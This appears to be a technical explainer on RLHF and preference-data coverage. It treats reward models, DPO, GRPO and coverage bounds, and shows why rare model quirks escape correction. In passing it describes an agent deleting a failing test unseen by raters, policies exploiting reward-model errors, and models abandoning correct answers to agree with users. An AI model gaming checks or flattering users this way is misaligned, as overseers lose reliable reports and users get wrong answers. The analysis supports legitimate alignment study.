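# Limited preference coverage in RLHF: how rare quirks escape correction and get amplified

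## How human preferences train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers train a second model on many thousands of these choices to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a general text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Many developers of chat assistants have since used some version of the method.

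People can compare only a small share of the answers a model could write, so RLHF relies on lessons from those comparisons generalizing to the rest. They often do, but generalizing is harder for habits so rare that raters hardly ever see them.

### From raw text to a rater's choice

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Reflection, an AI company, pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because web pages often list several questions in a row.

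Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and assembled examples for some 13,000 prompts. A prompt is whatever the user types. If the prompt is "Why didn't my bread rise?", the model replies with baking advice after SFT.

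The model does not always give the same advice, because it assigns a probability to every possible response and draws each reply at random from that distribution. The model in training, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy. For the bread question, one draw might be response A, which explains that old yeast may be dead, describes how to test it in warm water, and remarks that the loaf "has run aground". Another might be response B, which only recommends more kneading. A rater prefers A.

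Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a labeller's choice between them. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers collect comparisons because judging an answer is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative in the labeller's judgement. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels were still noisy, as the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

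### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the layer that predicts tokens for one that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with raters' choices they need a rule, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set it out. If the responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

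$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the result. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training uses this formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P$ for each pair. If the rater chose A and the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

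This calculation doesn't identify why A won. A probably won because of the yeast test, but the pair is equally consistent with a preference for longer answers or for talk of ships. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the factors combined in the single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

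With a reward model in place, human raters can step back. The policy generates rollouts, which are responses produced during training for scoring, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the ones that score well. The standard objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

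The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the response needs about $0.1 \times 2.3 = 0.23$ points of extra reward to offset the penalty.

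The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough will find poor responses that score highly. It limits drift on average, so it does not guarantee that a rare quirk stays rare. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many recent recipes for training models to reason turn the penalty off.

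InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to pursue this objective. A popular successor is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and compares each with its siblings. The result of that comparison is the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average for the same prompt:

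$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the bread and they score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four had scored the same, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers.

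GRPO applies a single advantage to every token in a response. If the top answer contains the stranded loaf, the words "has run aground" get the same +1.41 as the instructions for testing yeast. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, contrasts this with methods that supply a separate signal for each token. PPO tries to divide the credit among tokens, using an additional network that estimates the value of each one, but it too usually starts from one reward-model score for the whole answer. Over many groups, the updates to an irrelevant phrase should roughly cancel, provided that the phrase is as likely to appear in bad answers as in good ones. A rare phrase appears in few groups, so its updates have less chance to cancel.

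### Preference training without a reward model

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read in reverse, the solution gives a reward for any policy, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, leaving

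$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to fit the language model itself to the recorded choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the model's implied ranking is wrong. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no rollouts. Like GRPO, it treats the whole response, including the stranded loaf, as one unit.

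### What supplies the reward today

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Where possible, developers prefer to have a program check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the correct one or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever the task allows them because they need few resources and return the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. It also concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

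For open-ended work, many developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. A language model acting as judge assesses the response against each criterion, and a formula combines its verdicts into one score. The score therefore depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports a case in which automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

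An AI judge can also choose between two responses in place of a person. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the leading laboratories' latest models is not publicly known.

Reflection's detailed account of Beam shows how the parts fit together. To teach the model to follow formatting instructions, the company required each response to pass a short program that checked the format and to satisfy a judge that it had addressed the request, because models trained on the program alone learned to dodge the task. For helpfulness in conversation, it used a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Human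 preferences influenced training indirectly. Every two weeks, annotators rated fresh responses to 200–300 prompts, with five people rating each pair, and Reflection used their labels to recalibrate its judges.

Reflection's automated contest was well calibrated on average. It predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters put the figure at 56.3%. This match is good evidence about typical answers but weak evidence about unusual ones, because a habit that appears in one answer in five hundred barely changes an overall win rate. Rare habits are also easy to miss at the scale of Beam's reinforcement learning, which generated more than 100 million rollouts, with much of the training on coding and other checkable tasks.

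### Quirks, prevalence and coverage

A quirk is a recurring behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The stranded loaf would be an accident if it were the model's only nautical phrase, but a model that keeps describing failed recipes and late trains as shipwrecks has a quirk. Many quirks are odd but harmless, such as the words for creatures that spread through the answers of OpenAI's models.

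The prevalence of a quirk is the share of a model's responses that show it. Suppose that after SFT, two in every thousand responses contain a nautical phrase, a prevalence of 0.2%. The developers collect 10,000 comparisons of two responses each, so about 40 of the 20,000 responses will contain such a phrase. Suppose also that all 40 are about cooking or travel, and that the raters focus on the substance of the advice and ignore the nautical phrases.

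Now suppose that training raises the prevalence to 10% and that the phrases begin to appear in legal advice and in comments on computer code. The preference data still contain only 40 examples of the phrases, none of them from law or programming, so their coverage is poor. Coverage means how well the preference data represent the responses that the trained policy will produce, and it can deteriorate as the policy changes during training, even if the data stay the same. More generally, Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation can move the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, and that a reward model's accuracy on the old responses does not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. Fresh labels on the current model's responses, like those Reflection gathered, can help with a given quirk, but only if it appears in the sample and the annotators notice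 it.

Thin coverage can still produce good results. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The model had generalised beyond the individual examples in a way the developers wanted. A quirk could generalise in the same way, but it could also stay as common as it was after SFT, or disappear as the answers around it improve.

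## Why human raters never judge most behaviours

When a rater chooses between two responses, the choice gives information only about the features on which they differ. Liu and colleagues show this for a simple reward model that adds up weighted features. Fitting the model to raters' choices amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between responses, so any feature that both responses have or both lack cancels out. If neither answer about the bread calls the loaf stranded, the choice doesn't show what the rater thinks of nautical phrases.

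There are far more behaviours worth testing than any set of comparisons can cover. Suppose a model could have 1,000 verbal habits, and each could appear in any of 100 subjects and 20 languages. That makes 2 million combinations, and a reliable verdict on any one of them would take many comparisons. Nobody could list the 1,000 habits in advance, because quirks are behaviours that developers did not plan, so raters judge only the behaviours that happen to appear in the responses they receive.

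### What preference datasets contain

Outsiders know little about the preference data behind the leading models, so public datasets are the best available guide to it. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped disclosing who their annotators were or how they trained those annotators.

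NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent datasets with human labels, contains 40,476 comparisons labelled by a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. General requests make up 46% of the set, programming 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science, engineering and mathematics 12%. The prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots, so the mix follows what people commonly ask, and less common requests get far fewer comparisons. The programming language Rust accounts for 1.1% of the coding comparisons, or about 97, and Indonesian for 2.1% of the multilingual ones, or about 170.

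*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset called Community Alignment, from a project led by Meta researchers. In it, 3,603 people in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the open model Olmo 3 Instruct learned from a similar number of pairs, 259,922, but no person judged them. For about half, the developers had a large model write the preferred response and a much smaller model write the other. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. About 16% of the prompts were coding prompts, another 16% or so were precise formatting instructions, and 2.5% came from a multilingual collection.

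Everyday questions make up much of other open datasets too. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in four such datasets by type of task. Requests for information made up 37–51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6%. The table below adds dataset sizes from *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025).

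| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the labels | Size reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (posts on online forums) | 385,000 | People | *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 259,922 | AI judge or model size | *Olmo 3* |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | People | Zhang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | People | Zhang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | GPT-4 | *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* |
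| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | People | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 | People | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | People | *ResponseRank* |

The early datasets drew on fewer people, about 40 for InstructGPT and 115 for HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022 with comparisons in English only. Lambert mentions that Meta then collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Working in stages lets developers gather on-policy data, meaning preferences about responses from the current model rather than an older or different one.

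A public preference dataset mostly contains responses from models other than the one being trained. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a quirk that a newer model picked up in its own fine-tuning would appear there only by coincidence.

### How well raters agree

Even when a rater judges a response that contains a quirk, the label is noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

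The repeat rate gives a rough idea of how strong the preferences are. If a person picks the better response with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A repeat rate of 58.6% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.71$. This is a slight preference between two whole answers, and a preference about a single phrase will often be weaker.

Some datasets show much higher agreement because their developers remove disagreements before measuring it. Wang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those differed widely, and then calculated kappa. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it could also remove the rating of a careful annotator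 who, alone among five, notices the stranded loaf and marks the answer down sharply for it.

Djuhera and colleagues checked recorded choices against an independent reward model. In four of the datasets they studied, the model scored the recorded winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses.

Preference datasets can give opposite results even for a common behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether people prefer responses that validate the user. Raters often chose the more validating response in HH-RLHF and in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, but often rejected it in Community Alignment. The paper attributes the contrast partly to differences in how the projects collected their labels. Researchers can at least find and study this conflict because the behaviour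 is so common.

### How many comparisons bear on a rare quirk

Let $q$ be the prevalence of a quirk, and suppose that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same policy. The first shows the quirk and the second does not with probability $q(1-q)$, and the reverse has the same probability. The chance that a comparison is informative about the quirk, meaning that exactly one response shows it, is therefore

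$$2q(1-q)$$

If a behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 responses, almost exactly 1 in 5,000 comparisons will be informative about it. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons, somewhat larger than HelpSteer3-Preference, will contain about 10 informative ones.

With only ten noisy labels, an unpopular quirk can easily look preferred. Suppose that raters mildly dislike a quirk and reject the response that shows it 60% of the time. The number of comparisons the quirk wins out of ten then follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 0.4. It wins six or more about 17% of the time and exactly five about 20% of the time. If a model had 1,000 independent quirks like this, each compared ten times, about 166 would look preferred by chance. These figures don't show whether a reward model would favour those quirks, since it also draws on everything else it has learned.

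A strong dislike is much easier to detect. If raters reject a quirk 90% of the time, it wins most of 10 comparisons in only about one dataset in 7,000. Raters would probably dislike an answer that insults the user this strongly, so a few examples may be enough to discourage it. Having few comparisons is therefore a problem mainly for behaviours that are both rare and only mildly disliked.

Statisticians can calculate how much data a mild preference requires. Take a true preference of 55:45 against the quirk, and a test at the 5% level, which finds a preference in 5% of cases where none exists. To detect the real preference 80% of the time, the test needs

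$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

informative comparisons. The total depends on how rare the quirk is:

| Prevalence of the quirk | Informative comparisons in 50,000 | Total needed for 780 informative ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 390,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 39 million |

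Six of the eight datasets listed earlier are large enough to detect raters' preference about a quirk that appears in one response out of a hundred, but none is large enough for a quirk that appears in one out of ten thousand. That would take 3.9 million comparisons, or 65,000 hours at one minute each. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, so the comparisons would cost at least about $1.8 million at those rates. The cost is easier to justify because the same comparisons would serve for every other quirk of equal prevalence, but it is still more than three times the roughly $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract.

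These figures are optimistic because responses to the same prompt are rarely independent. Suppose the nautical phrases appear only in answers to questions about sourdough, which make up one prompt in 5,000, and that half of those answers contain a phrase. The overall prevalence is still 1 in 10,000, but only half of the sourdough comparisons will have exactly one nautical answer, so 50,000 comparisons yield 5 informative ones instead of 10. If every sourdough answer contained a phrase, none of the comparisons would be informative.

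Real data show the same clustering. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that about 6% of responses in the Olmo 3 preference data endorsed the user's stance. If the two responses in each pair were independent, exactly one would endorse the user's stance in about 30,000 of the 259,786 pairs examined. The actual number was 9,895, about a third of that.

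When responses do not differ on some point, people cannot express a preference about it. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models everyday prompts that people with different values would want answered differently. For example, some users who ask for help with grief want a religious answer and others want a secular one. The researchers sampled responses in sets of four, and on average only 15% of sets included a response that reflected traditional values. They then trained models on comparisons of this kind, using an AI judge that consistently favoured one set of values. The trained models beat the originals at expressing those values little more often than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, traditional values appeared in 60% of sets, and models fine-tuned on these sets beat the originals about 70–90% of the time.

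That remedy could also help with some quirks, because more varied responses give raters more to choose between. But the researchers knew they wanted variety in values and asked for it. That request would not necessarily produce one answer with a nautical phrase and one without.

### What raters overlook

An informative comparison helps only if the quirk affects the choice, and larger differences between the answers often outweigh small flaws. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55:45 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. Suppose a nautical phrase lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points, and the two answers otherwise differ by 2 points, with the nautical answer better half the time. The nautical answer will win 86% of comparisons when it is otherwise better and 10% when it is otherwise worse. That averages to 48%, so the raters' preference against the phrase shrinks from 55:45 to about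 52:48. Detecting that preference takes about 4,400 informative comparisons, or 22 million comparisons in total at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

Written explanations could recover some of this lost information. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to justify each choice in one or two sentences, and annotators explained 44% of the choices in Community Alignment. But someone with only two sentences to explain a choice between the bread answers will probably write about the yeast and leave out smaller differences.

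Other quirks become visible only across many conversations, since a rater has no reason to object to a single instance. The median annotator for Community Alignment made 67 choices among four responses each, and so saw about 268 responses. If a quirk appears in 1 in 10,000 responses, that annotator has a 2.6% chance of seeing it at least once. If all 3,603 annotators had done this much work, about 95 would have seen it, and about one would have seen it twice.

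Raters also can't easily see from a single pair of responses that different models write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. A rater can choose the better of two similar poems without knowing that many other models would have written much the same one.

Even datasets that deliberately include several languages cover them unevenly. Community Alignment has large samples in Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, besides English. HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages other than English, but 30% of its non-English portion is in Chinese. A quirk that appears in 1 in 100 Indonesian responses would produce about three informative comparisons among the 170 or so Indonesian ones in HelpSteer3-Preference. HH-RLHF would produce none, and only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in languages other than English.

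Long sessions are also hard to cover, because people usually judge only the end of a conversation. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators judged the last response, and the developers limited the preceding conversation to 2,000 words. An agent that works for hours on a software project may run commands and edit files hundreds of times before it reports back. Someone who compares two final reports won't learn that one agent deleted a failing test. The Olmo 3 developers used 227,579 tool-use prompts in supervised fine-tuning but none in preference training. Only 10,000 of their preference pairs involved several turns, and these differed only in the last turn.

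Blank and colleagues give an example of what can happen in this gap. They asked models multiple-choice questions, waited for a correct answer, and then objected with phrases such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. The researchers searched the preference data and found 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact. The model did not give way to a mistaken user in any of them. The researchers trace most of the rise to differences between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses, and no one would notice those differences by reading the pairs.

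Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may see little or none of it. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, developers built preference pairs by the same rule, treating the larger model's reasoning and answer as better. No person compared the two chains of thought. Reading them would have been slow because this version's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. Raters who compared only final answers would not see a habit confined to the reasoning, such as a fondness for nautical metaphors while planning.

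### Whether AI judges remove the limit

AI judges are cheap enough to overcome the shortage of comparisons, at least for moderately rare quirks. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. Human labels guided the judges for about 1 million of these, and language models and reward models selected and labelled the rest without further human annotation. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, 26 million pairs contain about 5,200 informative comparisons, which is enough to detect a 55:45 preference and even the diluted 52:48 one. At a prevalence of one in a million, they contain only 52.

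Collecting more verdicts reduces chance error but doesn't correct a judge's blind spots. If the judge is indifferent to nautical phrases, 5,200 verdicts will split about evenly, even if people would strongly dislike the phrases. If the judge slightly favours them, more verdicts will only measure that preference more precisely.

A judge's instructions partly determine what it notices. In the Skywork project, a language model first listed the desired qualities for each pair of responses and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two. A guideline for the bread question would probably call for correct causes and practical steps, without mentioning ships. The developers also looked for weak spots by finding pairs on which the reward model disagreed with human labels, then collecting similar pairs for the judges to label. This corrects known errors efficiently, but the search cannot start from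 a quirk that no human label has marked as an error.

Model judges also have biases. The Olmo 3 developers found that their GPT-based judge tended to favour longer responses, so they limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions of the data. That bias was easy to find because length is easy to count. Self-preference is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. A judge that shares a quirk with the policy may therefore fail to penalise the quirk, or even reward it.

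Once somebody has named a behaviour, an AI judge can look for it in far more data than any team of people could. Blank and colleagues used a language model, Sonnet 5, to score every pair in the Olmo 3 preference data for agreement with the user. The preferred responses agreed slightly less often than the rejected ones, at 5.93% against 6.41%. Where exactly one response endorsed a user's false claim, that response was labelled as preferred only 10.6% of the time. Pair by pair, the data discouraged the model from going along with mistaken users, yet after training on the data, the model gave up correct answers far more often.

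## What a reward model infers about responses it has rarely seen

A reward model can score responses unlike any that raters compared because it scores them by their features. A language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), and the simple reward model that Liu and colleagues describe takes a weighted sum of them. Raters may never have compared answers in Portuguese about flat pizza dough, but such an answer can still score well if it gives the right cause, for the same reason that good answers about bread did.

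The reward model scores a quirk in the same way. If it has a feature that detects nautical phrases, the weight on that feature raises or lowers the score of a response containing one, even if the weight is based on little evidence.

### How a rare feature gains weight

Suppose a reward model has only two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The first, $f_1$, is naming the correct cause of the user's problem, and the second, $f_2$, is a nautical phrase:

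$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

In each of 4,000 comparisons, exactly one of the two responses names the correct cause, and raters prefer that response 3,000 times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting weight for naming the correct cause is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(3000/1000) = 1.10$. In ten other comparisons, exactly one response has a nautical phrase and the two are equally good on the cause. Raters don't care about nautical phrases, so their choices are random, and the nautical response wins seven times. The weight for a nautical phrase is then $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. The reward model therefore gives a nautical phrase about three-quarters as much weight as a correct diagnosis, because of a result that chance alone would match or exceed 17% of the time.

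The standard error is 0.69 for the nautical weight and 0.04 for the other. A standard reward model outputs only the score, so reinforcement learning can't distinguish a well-supported point of reward from one that arose by chance. The weight also applies wherever the feature appears. Even if all ten comparisons were about cooking, this model would add 0.85 to the score of legal advice that contains a nautical phrase.

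A feature can also gain weight by being correlated with a quality that matters. Suppose that in eight of the ten comparisons the nautical answer is also the only one that names the cause, and that the answers match on the cause in the other two. At the usual rates it should win six of the eight and one of the two, which again makes seven. A reward model with both features can account for all seven wins without the nautical phrase, so it sets $w_2$ to zero. A model that cannot detect a correct cause gives the phrase the full 0.85. A weak reward model is especially likely to make this mistake, because judging a diagnosis takes knowledge of baking and detecting a phrase about ships takes very little. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that traces reliance on irrelevant features to two similar sources: an average tilt of the labels towards the feature, and a correlation between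 the feature and the qualities that matter.

Real reward models are neural networks that adjust their features as well as their weights, and developers often train them with a single pass over the data. Ten comparisons might therefore barely move the score of a nautical phrase. A hundred can be enough, at least when they all point the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on pairs of responses that were identical except for the formatting. The model favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.14% of a dataset of some 70,000 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. Bold text needed more examples:

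| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Tests won by the list version | Tests won by the bold version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

These added pairs carried a much cleaner signal than ordinary preference data because their two responses differed in nothing else. But a reward model can also learn a strong preference about an uncommon feature from ordinary data. The same paper examines a collection of 700,000 comparisons in which emojis appear in 0.49% of the preferred responses and 0.61% of the rejected ones. A reward model trained on that collection scored the version with emojis higher in only 15% of matched pairs. Although emojis were rare, the collection was large enough to include thousands of responses that contained them. A quirk found in one in 10,000 responses would have appeared in only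 about 140.

The table's first row shows a reward model favouring bold text 57.5% of the time although its preference data contained none. This lean is small, was measured on 200 pairs, and may come from the base language model that the researchers started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives stronger evidence for that kind of inheritance. It compared reward models trained on different base models, including Llama and Gemma, while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. Differences in values between the base models carried over to the reward models and proved durable. Where raters have provided almost no evidence about a quirk, its score may therefore depend mostly on what the base model associates with it, such as whether it links nautical phrases with vivid writing or with jokes.

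### The coverage coefficient

The danger of a mistaken score depends on how often the policy produces the response in question. Researchers measure this with the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the trained policy's probability of a response and the probability of that response in the data:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses raters compared. A coefficient of 1 means the policy's distribution is still $\mu$. The coefficient is infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under $\mu$.

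Take a single prompt with three possible answers, and let the prevalence of the nautical one rise from 0.2% to 10%:

| Answer | Probability in the data | Probability after training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 59.8% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Poor, plain | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Nautical | 0.2% | 10% | 50 |

The coverage coefficient is 50. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right about both plain answers but rates the nautical one 0.5 too high. On the data, its average error is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, which looks excellent. On the trained policy's answers, it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This is a 50-fold increase, the largest that a coverage coefficient of 50 allows. If the model had instead rated the good plain answer 0.5 too high, the average error would have grown by only a third.

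A single response with an extreme ratio can make this coefficient enormous, even when that response hardly matters. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a less sensitive version, the square root of the average squared ratio over the data. They prove that the error in a policy's average reward is at most this coefficient times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. In the example, this bound is 2.47 × 0.0224, or 0.055, just above the true error of 0.05.

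They also bound the coefficient by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. The prompt factor matters for quirks that spread between subjects. If raters compared no answers to legal questions but users ask many, the guarantee fails for those questions even when the policy's way of answering has not changed.

### Why low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows why high average accuracy is not enough to ensure a good policy. It scores a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. It calls a data distribution safe if *every* reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

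The paper proves that a data distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy, with regret of at least $L$, uses only responses that make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. The proof builds a reward model that is right almost everywhere but gives those rare responses very high scores. This hardly affects the average error because the responses are rare, but a policy that maximises the score will produce only those responses.

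Raters training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may have rejected many harmful answers in ordinary English but seen almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score the emoji version highly without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Developers can't always fix this by shifting data towards the neglected style. If the permitted error is 0.1% and there are at least 1,000 bad policies whose responses do not overlap, the responses of at least one policy must make up 0.1% or less of any data distribution. The paper concludes that no data distribution is safe under such conditions.

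A small enough error does restore the guarantee, provided that every response has some chance of appearing in the data. For one prompt and one response, the paper's sufficient condition simplifies to

$$\epsilon < \frac{p_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response in the data. If that probability is one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.00000007 of the reward range. The set of possible responses is so large that many will be far rarer than one in a million.

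The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model, does not remove the problem. By a further theorem, which covers RLHF with preference comparisons and this penalty, the guarantee still fails if every prompt has at least one poor response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. The researchers expect language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

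These worst-case results all show that a harmful reward model could fit the data, but not how often training would produce one. The researchers note that deep learning often does better than its worst case. A nautical phrase also does the user little harm, so a policy full of them might have low regret and pass the test. The theorems therefore matter most for rare behaviours that do serious harm. For milder quirks, they show only that a reward model can have a good average score and still make substantial errors.

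### When familiar features cover new responses

The worst case requires a reward model that can treat a rare response as unrelated to the rest. In practice, most new responses combine familiar features. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to reach a more hopeful result.

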